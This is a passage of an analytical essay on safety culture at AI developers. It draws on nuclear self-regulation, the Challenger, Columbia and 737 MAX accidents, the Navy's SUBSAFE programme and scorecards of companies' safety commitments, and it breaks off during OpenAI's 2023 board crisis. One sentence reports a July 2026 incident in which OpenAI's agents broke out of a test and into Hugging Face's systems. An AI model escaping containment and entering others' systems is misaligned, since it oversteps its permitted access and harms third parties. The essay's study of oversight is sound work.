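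AI developers could have a similar incentive if a regulator had the power to suspend unsafe models, because a suspension could mean weeks without revenue.

### Could AI developers police one another?

The table compares American nuclear power with the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models.

| | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 26 utilities in 2011 | About a dozen with published safety frameworks |
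| Effect of one company's accident on the rest | Public hostility and stricter rules for all | Similar, but rivals may also gain its customers |
| What inspectors examine | Established designs and written procedures | Models and safeguards that can change within months |
| What insurers can learn from | Decades of operating records | Few past losses |
| Regulator behind the scheme | Can close any reactor | No general power in the United States to block a model |

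The small number of AI developers is encouraging, since a few firms can watch one another more easily than hundreds can. Developers may also share a fate. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control. The voter backlash against AI could give developers the same motive. Chemical companies had that motive too, but King and Lenox point out that they were protecting a common reputation, which a trade association can improve through public relations as well as by reducing harm. A shared fate gives companies a reason to act together, but they may choose the cheaper method.

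Competition is a larger difference between nuclear power and AI. Hausman's results suggest that nuclear self-regulation does not depend on protecting companies from the market, but the new owners ran reactors the NRC had already licensed. Unlike AI developers, they gained nothing from being first with a new design.

Peer inspection would also be difficult for AI developers. Nuclear utilities mostly served different regions, so they could lend one another engineers without losing customers. An AI developer that let in a rival's engineers would expose research worth billions. Independent evaluators avoid this problem, and Anthropic's decision to give some of them employee-level access suggests that close inspection is possible. They would still lack an agreed standard of good practice. Experienced reactor engineers can recognise a carefully run control room, but AI specialists disagree about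 how much testing a new model needs.

Insurers could reward good practice once they knew which practices reduced losses, but they have little claims history, and past claims would be a poor guide to a new AI model with new abilities. They would also have to treat the most severe harms as nearly uninsurable, because a single event could exceed what any developer could pay.

The lack of a regulator is probably the most serious gap. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes share features including outside coercion, impartial checks on compliance and a forum for revising the rules. An AI counterpart of INPO could provide the checks and the forum. But if it found that a developer's safeguards were dangerously weak and the developer refused to improve them, it could not turn to a regulator with the power to stop the release.

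### Supervised self-regulation

The US financial industry has a self-regulator with this missing power. Brokers fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer called Mark proposes a similar body for AI, which could require developers to have experts look for weaknesses in each new model by attacking it before release.

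Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the supervising agency must approve. Safety staff from the companies would join the committees that write the audit rules. Industry funding would let the body offer salaries high enough to compete for specialists, which government agencies often cannot do. This arrangement would use the developers' knowledge to decide what counts as a good safeguard, which vague commitments leave open.

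Such a body could resemble either INPO or Responsible Care, depending on the details. Membership would have to be compulsory for developers, as FINRA membership generally is for brokers who deal with the public, or the least careful could stay outside. A statute would also have to give the body clear authority to penalise members, so that competition law did not restrict it as it had restricted the chemical association. If company directors outnumbered independent ones, they could write rules that suited all the companies. Mark accepts that industry might capture the body but argues that companies already influence policy through lobbying that the public cannot see.

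A close relationship between inspectors and officials carries a similar risk. Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman appeared at INPO's conference for chief executives in November 2025. The two bodies also jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety. Such cooperation helps a regulator learn what the industry knows, but it could also make officials slower to doubt what the industry tells them. A supervisor of AI developers would start with far less expertise of its own than the NRC has.

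## Accident investigations: how sincere safety cultures drift

Outsiders rarely see an AI developer's internal memos about a launch, but after a disaster, official investigators can read such memos and question the people who wrote them. Their findings give unusually detailed evidence of normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a departure from safety rules as normal because no disaster has yet followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts.

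### The shuttle's seals

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was made of steel sections, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not expect hot gas to touch either ring. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how they came to tolerate this contact.

In a 1977 test the joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but Thiokol did not think the movement would cause significant problems. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight.

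By December 1982 NASA had accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened. The shuttle's rules required a backup, so managers approved a waiver, but many of them still assumed the backup would work in all but exceptional cases. When erosion returned in February 1984, Thiokol relied on a calculation that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and on a laboratory test in which a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA approved the next flight on this margin of about 5%. Engineers now accepted a limited amount of erosion, which they had first seen as a sign that something was wrong with the joint.

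One safety check made the damage more likely. To confirm that the rings sealed, technicians forced air into each joint, which could blow holes in the protective putty and later let jets of hot gas through. In the first nine flights, only one ring in the joints between sections had a problem. After NASA raised the test pressure, more than half of the missions had problems with these rings. Engineers knew the test could contribute to the damage but kept the higher pressure, because at lower pressures the putty could hide a faulty seal.

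In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, inspectors found soot behind the primary rings. Thiokol acknowledged that cold made this more likely and concluded that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". On a flight that April, a primary ring near a booster's nozzle lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and only the backup held. The latest model had predicted a loss of at most 0.070 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, responded with a launch constraint, a formal requirement to deal with the problem before flying, but then waived it for six launches in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

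Each safe return seemed to confirm that the seals were good enough. By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because a vehicle with a 1 in 25 chance of destruction on each flight would survive 24 flights about 38% of the time.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. In a bench test, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with metal that moved as the joint would. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. But when NASA officials asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify his concern, he could not. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would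 not launch against it.

Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call. During it, Thiokol's managers broke off to confer in private. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until, by Boisjoly's account, it was clear nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position. He later told the commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", whereas Thiokol had always had to prove that it was. The engineers had good reasons for doubt but no proof that the seals would fail, so they lost the argument once the burden of proof moved to them.

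Challenger's joints were at about 31°F at launch. The managers had looked only at the temperatures of earlier flights with damaged rings, and these showed no pattern. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

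### Mistake or gamble

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette because each success encouraged managers to lower their standards a little. Vaughan disagrees. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as writing, "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'". She argues that engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly.

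Vaughan's later chapter, *System Effects*, explains why the warnings did not alarm them. When a flight with little or no damage followed a damaged one, engineers thought they had fixed the problem. An unprecedented failure seemed unlikely to recur, and frequent damage came to look like normal operation. Senior reviewers depended on the project teams for their information, so their reviews tended to endorse what the teams already believed. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work hides how serious a problem is, even though nobody is concealing it.

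Not everyone at Thiokol believed the seals were safe. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned of "loss of human life", and in October Bob Ebeling, a manager there, began a report with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked NASA to record the seal problem as closed, although its engineers were still trying to solve it. When the commission asked Brian Russell why he had drafted the request, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Even so, the launch could go ahead without anyone expecting a disaster or lying about the danger. Vaughan seems right about most of the people who made the decision, and Feynman about the risk they were taking.

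Sincerity therefore only partly protects a safety commitment. In the inequality M + R + pF ≥ G, a large M deters a developer from knowingly breaking its word, but it does not help if the developer's staff have gradually changed their idea of an adequate safeguard and do not think they are breaking the commitment.

NASA's second shuttle disaster suggests that remorse is not enough to prevent accidents either. After Challenger, the commission told NASA to set up a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but safety staff at NASA's centres still drew their funding from the activities they oversaw. Shuttles had survived foam strikes for years before one fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. The investigation board blamed NASA's "organizational culture and structure" as much as the physical causes, according to the House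 Science Committee's *NASA's Organizational and Management Challenges in the Wake of the Columbia Disaster* (2003).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

NASA was protecting its launch schedule and congressional funding, while Boeing was protecting its sales. When its rival Airbus announced a new version of the A320, Boeing could either design a new aircraft or modify the 737. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing chose the modification, which was faster and cheaper and would spare airlines expensive simulator training for their pilots.

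The modified aircraft had larger engines, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. It originally intended MCAS to push the nose down only in the rare cases when the aircraft pitched steeply upwards. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more authority over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor. Staff assessed each change and found it acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two airliners, and both crashed.

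Unlike an AI developer, Boeing needed a regulator's approval before it could sell its product, but its own employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to Barkett and colleagues, the House transportation committee found that FAA managers had overruled agency engineers who raised concerns about the process. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing cited the system's successful use on a military tanker as sufficient evidence of safety, although the airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots.

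Barkett and colleagues treat the Boeing case as normalisation of deviance, but it fits that description less neatly than Challenger does. They also write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode them under commercial pressure, which sounds more like a conscious trade-off. The distinction affects the remedy, because a large enough fine can deter a company from a trade-off it knows it is making, while unnoticed drift requires someone outside the team to review the evidence afresh. The FAA had the legal power to conduct such a review but left much of it to Boeing. A government with few AI specialists would be tempted to delegate in the same way.

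### The Navy's submarine programme

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is probably the best counterexample to these failures. The Navy created it in June 1963, two months after the submarine USS Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), Sullivan, whose office set the programme's technical requirements, told Congress that the Navy believes at least one faulty pipe joint gave way and flooded the engine room. Before the voyage, inspectors had tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, on the condition that testing not delay the ship, and found 14% of them substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's joints were faulty.

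SUBSAFE separates three jobs that one manager might otherwise hold. Programme managers handle cost and schedule. Technical authorities, who do not answer to them, set the standards and decide whether to allow exceptions. A safety office audits each submarine and the organisations that build and repair it, including the Navy's own headquarters. The Navy will not certify a submarine without records proving that the work met the requirements, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", so the burden of proof stays with the people who want to sail. The responsible official must also discuss and resolve any dissenting opinions before certifying.

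The programme also appeals to emotion. At annual training, staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Many designers and senior managers go aboard for sea trials, so they share the danger if the work is bad.

From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by the time Sullivan testified. It lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Sullivan was describing his own programme, and submarine design and fleet size also changed over those decades, so we cannot attribute the whole improvement to SUBSAFE. Forty years without losing a certified submarine is still an impressive record.

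SUBSAFE's culture also drifted. In the mid-1980s, audits and a review by senior engineers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy gave its auditors a more independent office and tightened compliance. Its culture had much the same weakness as NASA's, but the Navy had people whose job was to look for that weakness, and they found it before any certified submarine had sunk.

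SUBSAFE is therefore poor evidence that culture is enough. The private shipyards that build submarines face external enforcement, because the Navy can refuse to certify their work. Within the Navy, SUBSAFE shows that an organisation can enforce rules on itself for decades. This must be easier for the Navy because it won't lose customers to a rival if a submarine sails late. Yet NASA, also a government agency with no shareholders, drifted into disaster twice. So public ownership is not enough, and SUBSAFE's separate technical authority and independent audits probably account for much of the difference.

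An AI developer could copy this arrangement by giving someone outside the product teams the sole power to grant exceptions to its safety policy. OpenAI's policy instead lets the chief executive or a designee accept the remaining risk. Keeping such an office independent when a launch is worth billions would be harder than setting it up, because the executives or investors who created it could also abolish it. Equivalent records would also be hard to produce because there is no agreed standard for AI safeguards.

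Copying the posts and checklists would not be enough either. Kroll and colleagues criticise "solutionism", the assumption that a problem can be solved once and for all, and warn of safety rituals that people perform without asking whether they reduce risk. On this view, a developer must continually work on its safety culture. Their recommendations include senior safety posts and rewards for "curmudgeons", habitually critical people who might otherwise be unwelcome before a launch. They expect such measures to improve safety but not to guarantee it.

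### Four mechanisms in AI development

Barkett and colleagues also discuss the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which led the nuclear industry to set up its own inspectors. A relief valve stuck open, and contradictory instrument readings left the operators unable to work out what was happening inside the reactor. The plant's staff had grown used to handling small faults without reporting or analysing them, so the people who could have acted on those faults never learned of them. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued instead that accidents are inevitable in systems so complex and closely linked that small faults combine in unforeseen ways. If he is right, even an excellent safety culture would not be enough to prevent such accidents.

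From the three cases Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms, and they argue that all four now operate at AI developers.

| Mechanism | In the accidents | In AI development, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | A delayed shuttle schedule; Airbus's new aircraft | Competition between developers, and between the United States and China, makes safety tests look like obstacles |
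| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight with damaged seals | Good test results and uneventful releases stand in for evidence that the next model is safe |
| Structural secrecy | Faults at Three Mile Island that staff handled informally | Safety staff's findings may not reach, or change, the decision to release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing staff certifying Boeing's aircraft | Developers write, apply and enforce their own frameworks |

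They conclude that a strong internal safety culture is "necessary but requires external, independent oversight to function as intended". They want outside evaluators who can publish their findings and do not depend on the developer for access or money. Safety staff should be able to stop a release without being overruled by the managers responsible for the launch, and anyone who raises a formal objection should get a written answer. A wider release should require new evidence of safety, which would return the burden of proof to the people who want to launch.

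Parts of the comparison are loose. Barkett and colleagues call independent oversight of AI "embryonic", so it has hardly had time to erode. They say that people at AI developers who argue for caution now carry the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did, but the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 suggest that caution sometimes prevails. To argue against relying on past success, they cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. That incident shows a failure of containment, but it does not establish that earlier successes had made staff complacent.

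Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun". A developer that rewrites its safety policy may be lowering its standards, or it may have learned that an earlier rule was useless. They propose checking whether rules changed after new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or loosened after a rival's launch, which would suggest normalisation. The test is sensible, but a company can have both reasons in the same month, and outsiders may not know what its safety staff had found.

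They also concede that AI developers know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but they argue that awareness does not help much if the organisation's structure stays the same. The Columbia accident partly supports this. The Challenger commission had told NASA that its safety staff lacked independence, and NASA left much of that problem in place. But the commission had not named NASA's culture as a cause, as Vaughan points out, so NASA was only partly aware of what had gone wrong.

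### How often cultures drift

Investigators study disasters after they happen, so their findings show how a safety culture can fail but not how often it does. Suppose that 90 of 100 organisations work under strong production pressure, and that five of those 90 suffer a disaster while none of the other ten do. Investigators will find production pressure behind every disaster, but 85 organisations had the same pressure and no disaster. Learning that an organisation was under pressure would raise its estimated chance of disaster only from 5% to about 5.6%.

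Barkett and colleagues accept this limit and say their cases do not show how often drift ends in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in all the industries examined, including aviation, health care and oil. But researchers who study normalisation of deviance have reason to choose workplaces where they expect to find it. Hindsight also distorts the evidence, because it is easy to pick out afterwards the one warning that mattered from the many that did not. The shuttle had faults in many parts on every mission, and most of those faults never destroyed anything.

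Unlike accident investigations, the Navy's review in the 1980s found drift in an organisation that had not just had a disaster of its own. Auditors with similar access to several AI developers could count how often standards slip and how often someone corrects the slip in time.

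## Scorecards of AI developers' commitments

Few outsiders have had an auditor's access to an AI developer, so most attempts to assess whether these companies keep their safety commitments rely on what the companies publish. Scorecards based on this material cover many developers at once, so researchers can use them to compare companies founded on a safety mission with the rest of the industry.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises

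In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the promises that seven companies made in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original text. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count.

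Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, since the White House never specified how much a company must do to advance privacy or protect children.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. However, the paper's detailed table gives Palantir, a data-analysis company, full marks on this commitment, which would raise the average to 23% and leave 10 companies at zero.

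The seven original signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 42.5% for the September group. The original group had two more months to act, but both groups had at least 15 months, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the original group's business better. The gap is wider between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. Its six members averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 39.0%. Inflection, the only original signatory outside the forum, scored 37%, about the same as Adobe and Stability AI, which signed later. Building frontier models therefore seems to matter more than signing early, although Inflection is only one company.

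### Which promises left evidence

The scores allow a rough test of the cynical hypothesis that companies keep promises which also help their business or are easy to demonstrate. The table gives results for seven of the 30 indicators, with a judgement of how each affects the company.

| Indicator | Companies with enough public evidence, out of 16 | Likely effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 | Advertises the product |
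| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 | Costs very little |
| Have staff attack its models to find weaknesses | 7 | Takes expert labour but improves the product |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 | May put customers off |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 | Invites scrutiny |
| Test for every type of risk on the White House's list | 2 | Takes specialists in several fields |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 | May delay or restrict products |

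All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the same consortium, set up by a US government agency. Only five published a report on their models' safety, although it takes no more effort to write than a report on their abilities. Most of the other 11 had probably not done enough testing to have much to report. Among those 11, only Microsoft and Nvidia had shown that their staff test their own models by attacking them.

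The commitment to label AI-generated images and sound scored highest, averaging 92%, but this average is inflated because companies that made no image or audio models received the points automatically. The seven that did make them still averaged 84%, helped by a shared technical standard that many of them had adopted.

Two results count against the commercial-interest hypothesis. Eight companies showed no evidence of a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws in their AI systems, although such schemes are fairly cheap, protect the company's own product, and must be advertised if anyone is to use them. Securing model weights also protects valuable property, yet it had the lowest score. Ease of demonstration explains the weights result better than commercial interest does, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief.

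The data do not show whether the companies with no points for security broke their promise or kept it without saying so publicly. Some of them largely do not develop models and had few weights to protect. The data also do not show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed or compare them with companies that never did. Every company would have advertised its models' abilities anyway, for instance. The hypothesis can also easily seem better supported than it is, because anyone who judges the commercial value of each promise after seeing the scores can make the two match.

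### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence, including news reports and safety test results. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, which five returned. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

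Anthropic scored highest, with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The lowest marks were for plans to control AI that might match or exceed human abilities, where no company scored above a D+.

xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh since December 2025. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. They also criticised the company over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to mass-produce child sexual abuse material.

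Meta rose from sixth to fourth, partly because it tested its models more. Its written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The reviewers cited staff dissent over military contracts and complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind, and could not tell which of its internal bodies could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

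The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. Its chair, Max Tegmark, accompanied the grades with a warning that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". One of the 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and another records whether it answered the institute's own questionnaire. A less worried panel might well have given higher grades, but it is less clear that it would have ranked the companies differently, since those at the bottom had published very little on safety. Nor does the panel seem to have favoured xAI, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the company's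 founder, Elon Musk, was an early supporter of the institute.

Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, which let customers download a model and add their own safety controls. It also argued that outsiders can scrutinise open models, whereas a few closed companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else. The objection is partly fair, because the index mainly rewards controls that developers apply themselves. But customers who can add safeguards can also remove them. Releasing open weights would also not have prevented Mistral from publishing the frontier safety framework it promised at Seoul. Mistral was one of six signatories that had still not published one when the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the industry's frameworks in December 2025.

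### Pause commitments reworded

The index's most important finding for the question of ethos is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their commitments to pause. Under Anthropic's revised policy, a pause depends partly on what competitors do, and OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements on similar grounds.

SaferAI's evaluation, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. The newer version lets the company justify a release by arguing that its model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose, a provision that the older one lacked. Other changes made the policy harder to check:

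- The older version called a model dangerous if it could speed up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024. The newer one refers only to "historical rates".
- The company had written that its argument for a model's safety "will be updated" in response to new tests and threats. It now "may be updated if deemed necessary".
- The older version named three internal councils that might review decisions, and the newer one mentions an "appropriate governance function".

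In its framework, as Stelling and colleagues assessed it, Meta promised to stop development if safeguards failed, but only for a model that "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once a rival's model could enable the same scenario, the promise would no longer cover Meta's model.

Clauses like these could lower standards across the industry without any company making a large change. Suppose two developers alternate releases, and each allows its new model to be up to 10% riskier than its rival's latest. If every release used the full allowance, the risk after ten releases would be about 2.6 times the original level, although each developer could truthfully say that it had added only a little each time. The Frontier Model Forum defends some flexibility because a fixed threshold could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others proceed with weaker safeguards. That is a serious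 argument, but it implies that a single company's ethos cannot maintain standards unless something also binds its rivals.

Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and xAI gave no clear justification for changing their commitments, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards. xAI's case looks worse. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the limits on hacking ability in xAI's draft framework, and xAI removed those limits from the final version, published in August. The final version also replaced "would" with "may" in much of the text, and changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency to "we may notify".

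### Scoring culture from documents

Stelling and colleagues rated the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most frameworks fell well short of what other companies in the industry were already doing. The Emirati company G42 came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped write its framework, which the paper discloses and which is a reason to treat that score with caution.

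Three of the criteria concern risk culture: whether leaders commit to managing risk, whether staff consider risk in their daily work, and whether staff can speak up safely. The evaluators scored all three from the text of the frameworks alone. NVIDIA received 75% for daily practice because it described safety drills and interviews in which engineers discuss early signs of danger. Anthropic received 90% for speaking up because it promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and no non-disparagement agreements that could stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

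xAI shows the weakness of this method. It received 50% for leadership after writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", and another 50% for daily practice, partly because it said it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Google DeepMind received 10% for leadership. Few people who compared the two companies' conduct would conclude that xAI's leaders took safety more seriously, and about seven months later the index's reviewers could find no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Advertised values had proved a similarly poor guide in Guiso and colleagues' study of ordinary companies.

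A written promise can still support a culture if staff can use it. An engineer whose employer has publicly ruled out retaliation can cite that promise when a manager threatens her job. A statement that leaders take safety seriously gives her much less to rely on. The criterion on speaking up is therefore probably the most informative of the three, although Meta's record suggests that a reasonable policy does not guarantee good treatment.

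### Does a safety mission predict performance?

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two large developers whose founders made safe or beneficial AI their central purpose. The table compares them with five companies that had other origins or businesses. The first column of scores uses the totals in Wang and colleagues' detailed table.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
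|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Apple | 13% | Not assessed | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The two mission-led developers lead every column. If the nine companies in the index were ranked at random, these two would take the top two places one time in 36, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Three other explanations are harder to rule out.

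Company size does not explain much of the difference in scores, although a large company can afford more lawyers, testers and report writers. Apple is one of the largest companies in the world and scored 13%, while OpenAI and Anthropic are much smaller than Google. Closeness to the frontier explains the scores better. Apple and most of the September signatories were not building the most capable models, and many of the White House promises concerned dangers that only such models pose. However, xAI scored lower than the other four developers that Stelling and colleagues place at the frontier.

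Public scrutiny is the hardest factor to separate from mission. Journalists and researchers examine a company more closely when it claims to put safety first, and such a company has more to lose by publishing nothing. It may publish a good framework because its staff care, because customers and recruits expect it, or both. Scrutiny alone isn't enough to produce a good framework, since xAI has had plenty of it. But a company may respond more to criticism if its public identity depends on safety.

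Google DeepMind provides the fairest comparison, because it also works at the frontier and attracts close attention. On the White House commitments, Google scored 23 of 30 points, compared with 24 for Anthropic and 25 for OpenAI. In the index, Google DeepMind received the same letter grade as OpenAI. The gap is large only in the framework ratings, which depend entirely on how a company writes its own policy. In the index's underlying scores, Google DeepMind (2.01) was about twice as far above xAI (0.65) as it was below Anthropic (2.66). Companies without a founding safety mission thus differ widely, so something other than mission must account for much of the variation.

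The mission-led developers published more, tested more and gave staff clearer ways to report problems, but, like Google DeepMind and Meta, they weakened their commitments to pause. Companies with no framework escaped this criticism only because they had made no detailed promise to weaken, so a list of retreats can make the more ambitious companies look worse than they are. On this evidence, a safety mission is associated with better everyday practice, and perhaps causes some of it, but it did not protect the commitment to pause, which would have required the greatest sacrifice.

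### What publications leave out

All three scorecards can miss good practice that a company keeps private and give credit for promises it does not carry out. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it had to assume official reports were truthful, could not assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, and may have undervalued safety culture because it is hard to measure. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework described a process but not how good the process was, so a company could score well for a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model.

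Scores can also hide contradictory conduct. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because the company worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platform makes some abuse impossible to detect. They credited helpful steps regardless of what else a company did, to treat all companies alike. In 2026 the index's reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety.

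Publishing scorecards may change the behaviour they measure. The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to create reputational pressure, and Tegmark told Axios that they already influence discussions inside the companies. That pressure adds to the commercial incentive for safety, but rewriting a policy is usually easier than improving a safeguard. If companies respond mainly by rewriting policies, future scores will rise faster than safety.

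The same pressure can discourage candour. OpenAI was the only company to tell the index's reviewers how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it disclosed that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use. Other developers may have done the same or worse but disclosed less for the reviewers to criticise.

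## OpenAI: a nonprofit mission under commercial pressure

OpenAI came first or second on all three scorecards, but published policies show little about what happens inside a mission-led developer when its mission conflicts with its investors' interests. OpenAI has faced that conflict for most of its eleven years. Its leaders tried to settle it in advance with ownership rules that put a nonprofit board in charge and limited what investors could earn.

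### A nonprofit that needed investors

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory to develop AI for the benefit of humanity without having to earn a financial return. Its charter, published in 2018, made the unusual promise that if a careful project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer that meant this promise would have almost no enmity towards such a rival.

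Large models soon cost more than donors were giving. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Musk had contributed $38 million. To raise more money, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, which it said the nonprofit would govern (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023.

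The cap on returns was a loose version of the non-distribution constraint. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Until their returns approached that limit, investors had the same reason to want fast growth as shareholders in any other company. The mission's main protection was therefore the nonprofit's board, which could dismiss the chief executive and did not answer to investors.

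### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board used that power on 17 November 2023. It dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave few details. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

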